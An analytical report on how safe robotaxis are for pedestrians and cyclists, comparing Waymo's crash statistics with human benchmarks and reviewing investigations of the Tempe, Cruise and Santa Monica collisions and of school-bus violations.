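A single national percentage for unreported crashes may not suit every group of road users. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* compared American road safety data with hospital records and found that the road data missed about 16% of non-fatal pedestrian injuries and 37% of cyclist injuries. Using those percentages would lower the number of pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers over Waymo's miles from 93 to about 75, and raise the number of cyclist crashes from 65 to about 70. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes and nine cyclist crashes would still be far fewer.

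Location makes a larger difference. Suppose human drivers injure one pedestrian per million miles in a city centre and 0.1 in the suburbs. If they do 10% of their driving in the centre, their rate for the whole city is 0.19. The right benchmark for a taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre is 0.73, nearly four times as high. Waymo adjusts for this by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each one by the miles its own cars drive there. Teoh and colleagues instead use the average for the whole urbanised area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars did not operate during the study.

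Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. The taxis may therefore do a larger share of their driving at night, when pedestrians are harder to see but fewer are out. It is unclear which effect is larger.

Both benchmarks also describe the average driver, and that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) objects that companies generally compare themselves with this average, which also includes many older cars without modern safety equipment. Teoh and colleagues reply that how people actually drive and how well they could drive are both legitimate comparisons. The average driver is the right comparison for a pedestrian who wants to know whether she would be safer if taxis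 like these replaced today's traffic, but it does not show whether the company could reasonably have made the taxis safer.

### What Waymo's figures show

The table gives Waymo's injury crashes up to June 2026. As before, the confidence intervals treat the benchmark as exact.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.16) |
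| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.37) |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.64) |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) |

On these figures, driverless fleets do not shift risk from people in vehicles to people outside them. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%, compared with 82% for all injury crashes, the opposite of what Geffen feared. Rear-end crashes, which mainly endanger people in vehicles, fell the least.

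These were still Waymo's latest figures in late November 2026. The headline of Carscoops' September article, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), comes from another part of the same release, which shows about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's summary does not break these crashes down by who was hurt, so it cannot show whether the cars prevent serious injuries to pedestrians as effectively as slight ones.

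Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistical test. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes of all kinds, and only some of those would kill a pedestrian or cyclist.

### Four crashes in 50 million miles

Teoh and colleagues classed 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars as crashes a person would, or might, have reported to the police. The cars had driven about 50 million miles by the end of 2024, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. But the results for bystanders are based on four crashes, one with a pedestrian and three with cyclists.

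| | Pedestrians: Waymo | Pedestrians: Teoh and colleagues | Cyclists: Waymo | Cyclists: Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 7 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Expected of human drivers | 93 | 4.2 | 65 | 2.5 |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.060 |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 0.34 | 0.084 | 0.24 | 0.050 |
| Rate ratio | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.19 |
| 95% interval | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.03 to 1.69 | 0.06 to 0.26 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

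The IIHS study had too few expected crashes with cyclists to confirm that Waymo's cars are safer for them. Even if the cars had hit no cyclists, the interval for the crash ratio would have run from 0 to about 1.5. The study's result for pedestrians is compatible with anything from a 97% reduction to a 69% increase. That result also depends on how the researchers read a few reports, since the pedestrian ratio would have been 0.71 if they had kept two more crashes.

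For cyclists, the two intervals do not overlap. The ratios are far apart because the human benchmarks differ widely. The crash rates of Waymo's own cars, 0.060 and 0.033 per million miles, are compatible, because chance could easily produce that difference with only three crashes. At Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have hit 12 cyclists in 50 million miles, so three crashes would give a ratio of 0.25.

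An earlier version of Waymo's analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), shows how much this choice affects the results. It covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, nearly the same driving that Teoh and colleagues studied, and reports statistically significant reductions in injury crashes with both pedestrians and cyclists.

### Why the human benchmarks differ

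Waymo's benchmark is about four times as high as Teoh and colleagues' for pedestrians and nearly five times as high for cyclists. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47, which leaves a gap of roughly three. Most of the rest probably comes from location, as the benchmarks for injury crashes of every kind suggest:

| | Waymo's benchmark per million miles | Teoh and colleagues' human rate | Waymo's divided by theirs |
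|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.44 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.28 | 5.2 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, under-reporting alone explains the difference. In San Francisco, a gap of more than three and a half times remains. Waymo's cars drove in the dense city there, while the IIHS average includes suburbs around the bay. A benchmark that includes the suburbs is likely to understate how many pedestrians and cyclists human drivers would have hit in the San Francisco area, where Waymo has driven 30% of its miles.

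Waymo's results depend on the benchmark, and its latest crash counts look weaker against the lower IIHS rates. Over 271.3 million miles, those rates predict about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes. Waymo had seven and nine, which gives ratios of 0.31 (0.12 to 0.63) and 0.66 (0.30 to 1.25). This comparison is harsh on Waymo because it does not adjust for location or for injuries that human drivers did not report. However, the IIHS count includes pedestrian crashes without an injury, which favors Waymo.

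The reduction for pedestrians therefore holds on either benchmark, although its size is uncertain. The evidence for cyclists is weaker because it depends on Waymo's adjustments. The location adjustment is sound in principle, and outside researchers can check it because Waymo publishes the human crashes and its own mileage for each small area. They would still rely on crash reports and mileage from the company. Teoh and colleagues made independent judgements but used the same two sources.

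### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, for instance on the way to a passenger or a charger. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which someone was on board.

Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes, of which 40 hurt only people in the driver's own car and 60 hurt someone outside it. A robotaxi fleet that drives exactly as they do, but is empty half the time, will have 20 crashes that hurt only its own passengers and 60 that hurt someone outside. The fleet has 20% fewer injury crashes, but people outside its cars are no safer.

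Jang estimated the size of this effect from the share of crashes that hurt anyone, which was 66% for human-driven vehicles, 28% for driverless ones overall, and 44% for driverless ones with people on board. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the difference between human-driven and driverless vehicles. The estimate is rough because a car carrying a passenger may take different routes, at different times and speeds, than an empty car repositioning itself.

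Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence that the cars avoid violent collisions with other vehicles, but it is little evidence about the safety of pedestrians, who are too light to set off an airbag in most collisions.

The separate ratios for pedestrians and cyclists are largely unaffected by the problem, since the injured person is outside the car in any case. They therefore measure bystanders' safety better than the overall reduction in injuries does, though they are based on far fewer crashes.

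### Harm without contact, and added traffic

When Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, it excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was standing in a legal parking space. Police records do not count such vehicles either, so the exclusion keeps the comparison fair. As a result, neither rate includes a cyclist who swerves around a stopped car and falls or is hit by a car coming from behind. The Standing General Order has covered incidents to which a company's car allegedly contributed, so some of these cases are on record, but no comparable count exists for human drivers.

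Contact does not prove that the driverless car was at fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from Miami Beach in July 2026. A driver made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo car. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's comparison includes all crashes with contact in the areas it covers, whoever was at fault, for both its own cars and the human benchmark.

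Rates per mile also ignore how many miles there are. Waymo argues that total crashes would rise only if its service increased overall driving by more than 80%, because its cars have over 80% fewer crashes of the kinds it measures. That is not the right threshold. If robotaxis replace some human driving, the total stays the same when:

robotaxi miles for each human mile replaced = 1 / rate ratio

At Waymo's ratio for pedestrians, the fleet could drive 13 miles for each human mile it replaced, including miles without a passenger, before pedestrian injuries rose. For cyclists, the limit is 7 miles at Waymo's ratio but only 1.5 at a ratio of 0.66. A taxi that drives empty to each pickup could come close to 1.5 miles for each human mile it replaces. A trip that replaces a walk or a bus ride removes no human driver from the road, so every mile of it adds some risk for bystanders. Waymo points to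 studies in which shared driverless cars reduce total traffic, while Teoh and colleagues warn that added traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of having fewer people in the cars. Resolving this disagreement would require data on which trips the taxis replace.

### The mix of crash types

Jang studied the types of crashes driverless cars have rather than their crash rate. This requires no mileage data, so the study can include every company that files federal reports. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026, used a language model to sort the written accounts into standard crash types, and compared the incidents up to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

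Under every definition Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes. The share in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share involving no other road user was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, whereas human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

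None of this shows whether bystanders are safer. Jang puts pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and animals in one category and reports no firm result for it. Even if pedestrians were counted separately, their share of collisions would be hard to interpret. If a fleet cut its collisions with vehicles from 80 to 8 and with pedestrians from 20 to 10, the pedestrian share would rise from 20% to 56% even though pedestrian collisions had halved.

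For bystanders, the study is more useful for the faults it exposes in the federal data. The companies write the crash accounts in that data. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified this from the written account in only seven. In 7.5% of injury crashes, the account omitted an injury that the company had entered elsewhere on the form. Teoh and colleagues also relied heavily on these accounts to decide which crashes a person would have reported, so they may have wrongly excluded some.

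Companies have recorded the operator of a driverless car differently, which could mislead anyone who searches the data for driverless crashes. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A search for crashes between 2021 and 2024 with no operator returns 456 incidents, and 455 of them are Waymo's.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims can count crashes that no one reported to the police. In a third-party claim, someone seeks compensation for an injury or damage for which they hold the insured party responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites research by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that found nine third-party claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles. These were 88% and 92% fewer, respectively,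 than for human drivers in the same areas.

The Swiss Re research also compared Waymo with only recent human-driven models, which partly addresses the objection about old cars. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The injury figure is imprecise because it is based on only two claims, where about 25 would have been expected. That count is compatible with a reduction anywhere from 71% to 99%.

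Unlike crash rates, claims partly reflect who was responsible. But the published totals do not separate pedestrians and cyclists from people in other vehicles, and two injury claims are too few to break down. The totals may also miss people who were badly hurt but never made a claim because they believed the collision was their own fault. The claims therefore support the finding that Waymo's cars cause less harm overall, but provide almost no evidence about bystanders in particular.

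Jang's pricing study also examines how far an insurer can apply Waymo's record to a new city. It used 648 reported crashes over 116 million miles in four urban areas, with more than 90% of those miles in three of them. Its model gives a city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46 in the estimate for that city, and the rest comes from experience elsewhere. A new city may have more pedestrians or differently timed traffic lights, and each software release can change how the cars behave. A low average crash rate in Phoenix over several years is therefore limited evidence about the rate in Boston, or about the rate in Phoenix after the next software release.

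### Fleets without published mileage

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. US federal rules require the others to report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate their crash rates from the federal data.

Zoox, another American robotaxi company, had 53 incidents in Teoh and colleagues' sample, ten of them serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police. The researchers classed none of the ten as driverless operation, so they offer little evidence of how Zoox's cars perform with nobody at the wheel. Without mileage, it is also impossible to tell whether ten crashes is a good or bad record.

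Cruise's record shows that other driverless fleets can't be assumed to match Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's early driving in San Francisco with that of human Uber drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, and Cruise's was significantly higher. For crashes with vulnerable road users, the rate for Cruise's main driverless service was not dramatically different from the human drivers' rate. Both fleets were small and early, and Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but the two companies had been driving in the same city.

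Tesla's robotaxis have no comparable crash rate either. Tesla also sells private owners a supervised system, whose safety, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* points out, depends partly on a person who watches the road and steps in. Crash figures for that system measure the software and the person together, so they cannot be used as a driverless rate.

The Standing General Order applies only to American roads, so the crash reports filed under it don't cover the robotaxis that Chinese companies run in China. Waymo's results cannot substitute for the missing data because the streets, traffic and software all differ.

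### Age, disability and place

No public dataset lets anyone compare how often driverless cars and human drivers injure children, older people or disabled people. The federal crash report form records the type of road user and the worst injury, but has no field for the person's age or disability. When a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, the child's age became public because federal investigators opened a case.

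Police records of crashes involving human drivers give ages, so a benchmark for child pedestrians is possible. A benchmark for disabled people is harder to produce. Teoh and colleagues have categories for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists but not wheelchair users. They also had to leave electric scooters out of the comparison with human drivers because the police data did not identify them.

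The available data partly cover where crashes happen, but only for Waymo. The street names and the day are redacted in the public version of the Miami Beach report. Waymo publishes its mileage by small area and the locations of its crashes, though some reports from 2025 lack postal codes. Researchers could use these data to compare Waymo's overall crash rate across neighbourhoods, but not its rate of crashes involving bystanders, because seven pedestrian crashes across five urban areas are too few and none of these sources records how many people walk or cycle in each place.

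Publishing pedestrians' ages would already be informative about children's risk. Suppose a tenth of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers involved a child, and one of Waymo's seven did. The ratio of Waymo's crashes to expected crashes would be 0.11 for children, with an upper limit of about 0.6. Wheelchair users are a much smaller group. If human drivers would have injured one wheelchair user over the same distance, a Waymo record with no such injuries would still be consistent with a true ratio anywhere from 0 to 3.7.

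## Investigations of individual collisions

Unlike crash rates, an investigation can often explain a single collision in detail, because an automated car records what its sensors picked up, how the software interpreted it and when the brakes came on. Two federal agencies investigate these collisions in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them. NHTSA looks for defects and can require recalls. Both rely heavily on data from the company they are investigating.

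### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's test car was approaching at 45 mph, the speed limit, with an employee in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software interpreted her:

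| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
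| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. After four seconds of tracking, it still had not identified that she was crossing.

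The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and that label might not have helped much. Uber had programmed the software to assign pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road, only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept the same label for that person long enough. Uber had reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

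At 3.9 seconds the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped with gentle braking of about 3 m/s². By 1.2 seconds it could no longer stop in time. Uber had programmed the software to hold off emergency braking for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the employee could take over, but it gave her no alert when that second began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. (NTSB's first account, in 2018, put the start of the emergency at 1.3 seconds and described emergency braking simply as disabled.)

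The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. If it had reached its permitted maximum braking of 7 m/s² within 0.3 seconds of recognising the emergency, it would have hit her at about 27 mph, with less than half the energy. Uber's limits on how quickly braking could build up also prevented this.

The employee was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. Ranking the employee's inattention above Uber's failures is debatable, because NTSB itself calls such distraction a typical effect of supervising automation. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it had switched off Volvo's built-in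 emergency braking.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's history when it relabeled the object, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. Volvo's automatic braking stayed on, each car carried two employees, and testing was limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The city also replaced a decorative brick path on the central strip, which had looked like a footpath, with rocks that are hard to walk on.

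People in Tempe had no say in Uber's tests. Arizona did not even require the company to apply for permission. The NTSB recommended that the state require applications and have experts review them, but did not recommend consulting residents.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. A filing by Cruise (2024) to California's utilities regulator contains a reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

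| Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 38.3 | The robotaxi detects her and correctly labels her a pedestrian |
| 7.9 | She steps into the road |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane; the robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, at the last moment when braking could prevent contact |
| 0.25 | The robotaxi starts braking from 19.1 mph |
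| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |

The planner compared the robotaxi's path separately with the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan, but it did not check whether she and the Nissan might hit each other. The robotaxi therefore sped up slightly after the first collision, although braking at about 1.5 m/s² would have stopped it before it reached her.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but its figures show that this was a close call. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision within 2.1 seconds could have stopped, and Exponent puts reaction times to an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the robotaxi could have avoided the impact in several ways. Both conclusions can be right, because software that has been tracking everyone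 nearby should be able to react faster than a surprised driver.

The robotaxi ran over the woman and stopped. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was A Big Enough Deal To Fix The Cars* quotes Exponent's finding that just before impact, the lidar sensors used to detect collisions had only one raised leg in view. As Shepardson reported, the software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

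The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked her. The software had also misjudged the car's position; the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that Cruise had designed the pull-over as a safety measure. Clearing the lane protects passengers and other traffic, but when someone is underneath the car, the safe response is for the car to stay still.

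The woman survived with severe injuries. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software that controlled what its cars did after a collision. The recall affected 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests the simpler precaution of having a robotaxi that has hit a pedestrian wait for a remote employee's confirmation before it moves.

Cruise's account of the crash left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report is in the same Cruise filing, found that an engineer had described the dragging in an internal message at 3:45 am. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators later that day. Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection spoiled the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging. The clip Cruise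 showed to journalists ended before the robotaxi hit the woman.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report contains almost nothing about how the two companies dealt with each other.

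Prosecutors took a harsher view. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes a November 2024 agreement in which Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Cruise's written report the day after the crash left out that the robotaxi had dragged the woman, and its next report, ten days after the crash, did not correct the omission. Anyone counting crashes from these reports would have recorded the woman as injured but missed how the robotaxi made her injuries worse.

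Residents and city agencies could comment before the state let Cruise expand its paid service in August 2023. City agencies objected but had no power to block the expansion.

### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving away from an elementary school where it had just dropped off a passenger. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and hurried across the road between it and the SUV ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

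Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a company statement that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Waymo's own model. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Waymo's comparison is plausible because software can react faster than people, but it assumes that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph.

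NHTSA is asking about that speed as part of its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. The limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Waymo's own figures suggest that 15 mph would have been slow enough. The distance a car needs to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of its speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph gives:

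17² − 6² = 253

For a stop from 15 mph, the figure is 15² = 225, so a car at that speed would have needed less braking distance than the Waymo car had. It would also have travelled a shorter distance before the brakes acted. This assumes the girl came into view at the same distance, although a slower car would have reached her slightly later, when she was further across.

The same reasoning applies to a human driver. If the Waymo car took 0.3 seconds to react and braked at 8 m/s², Waymo's figures imply that an attentive human driving at 14 mph would have hit the girl at about 6 mph, as the car did. Driving 3 mph slower than the car would have made up for the human's slower reactions.

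The next table gives the highest speed at which a car could stop in time for someone who steps out from behind a vehicle, again with braking of 8 m/s². For human drivers, it uses the 1.5-second reaction time that Exponent gives for an obvious hazard straight ahead.

| Distance when the person appears | Software reacting in 0.3 seconds | Human reacting in 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 11 mph | 4 mph |
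| 5 m | 15 mph | 7 mph |
| 10 m | 23 mph | 12 mph |

No practical speed protects someone who steps out a metre ahead, and a taxi that crawled past every parked vehicle would be of little use. But children are likely to run out near a school at predictable places and times. Slowing from 17 to 11 mph for 100 metres adds about seven seconds to a trip, and the car in this case had no passengers.

Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Where she crossed may explain the collision, but it does not settle how fast the car should have been going, since speed limits near schools are low partly because children cross in the wrong place.

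The NTSB's March 2026 account is preliminary and gives no probable cause, and NHTSA has not published a conclusion on whether the software was defective. If there was a failure, it was in the planner's choice of speed. Neither agency's account mentions a change to the software after the crash, or any role for pupils or parents in deciding how Waymo's cars drive near the school.

### Passing stopped school buses

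American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA later said the car had come out of a side street and turned across the front of the bus, passing near children who were getting off.

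Waymo traced the problem to a feature designed to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a release that summer changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. This prediction error led the planner to prioritise the bus's progress over the safety of the children getting on or off.

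Waymo finished updating all the affected vehicles on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. It knew of 12 citations but no collisions. By late January the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, and Blad reports that some came after the recall.

A remote employee can also cause a violation that the software had avoided. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote employee in Michigan a query asking whether the bus's signals were active. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) counts five human-driven vehicles that also passed the bus during the same stop.

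On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total has not been made public. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA counted incidents until November 2026, the period after the fix contained roughly four times as many school weeks, so most of the incidents would fall in that period even if the weekly number had dropped by 70%. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and report it.

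Acting on behalf of its pupils, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while they were travelling to and from school, and Atlanta's made a similar request. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the Austin district said that Waymo had refused. The districts could make requests and report violations to the police, but Waymo did not need their agreement to operate.

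### A blocked kerb and a runaway drone

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a Starship delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp. In an essay for CityLab, she described having to force her wheelchair up over the kerb to get out of the road. This was a planning failure that put her in danger, because the robot was waiting to cross in the one place she needed to leave the road. The university paused the trial after she complained publicly, and the robots later returned.

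At Goodwood in southern England, a 95 kg drone stopped responding to its remote pilot during a demonstration in July 2019, and its emergency cut-off did not work. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace used by airliners. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses, whose residents had no say in whether it flew near them. Nobody was hurt. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found in 2021 that the aviation regulator had permitted the flight without inspecting the drone, relying on the operator's paperwork, some of which was untrue. The branch made 15 safety recommendations. A person was flying this drone, but an automated one also needs a reliable way to end a flight.

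### Why cases cannot give a rate

In Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica, the car detected the person before hitting her, so a lower rate of missed detections would not on its own have prevented any of these collisions. But three cases are too few to estimate how often detection fails. Even if they were a random sample, finding no missed detections among them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with missed detections causing up to 63% of all collisions. The sample is also far from random, because agencies investigate crashes that are severe, involve children or attract publicity.

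An injury rate can look normal even when a fleet has a dangerous fault. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have injured one or two pedestrians over that distance, so Cruise's count looks unremarkable. But 950 cars had the same fault, and any of them might have dragged a person trapped underneath. The school-bus violations do not appear in an injury rate because no car hit a child.

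The reverse problem is that a collection of failures leaves out the encounters that ended safely. Austin's 23 violations would be a failure rate of 2.3% if Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped buses there, but 0.023% if they had met 100,000. Blad cites an estimate that human drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, which also leaves out the safe encounters. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If it published how many of those buses were stopped for children, and how many of the stopped buses its cars passed, NHTSA could calculate the violation rate before and after the fix.

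## Surveys of what risk the public accepts

Someone has to decide how low a crash rate should be, however precisely researchers measure it. One approach is to find out how much risk people accept, either by studying the risks they already live with or by asking them.

### Starr's factor of a thousand

In 1969 Chauncey Starr used accident records to infer which risks people accept, assuming that society had already found a reasonable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. For each activity he estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars. He drew one curve through activities that people choose, such as skiing, and another through those they can hardly avoid. Comparing the curves, he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones for the same level of benefit. If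 that is right, a risk that is acceptable to a taxi's passengers could be far too high for the people the taxi drives past.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data and called any ratio between acceptable voluntary and involuntary risk speculative. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another method. Starr thought acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the ratio he was trying to measure. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to his data, the curves crossed, so at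 one level of benefit the acceptable voluntary and involuntary risks were equal.

Starr attached caveats to his results, but others often cited the results without enough qualification. The results are also hard to apply to bystanders, because traffic is a single point in the data, which combines people who chose to drive with the pedestrians they hit. And a pedestrian who walks beside traffic reveals little about what risk she accepts if her only alternative is to stay at home.

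In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The members generally considered current risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. They accepted more risk from activities they found more useful, so Starr was partly right about benefits.

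### How much safer a driverless car must be

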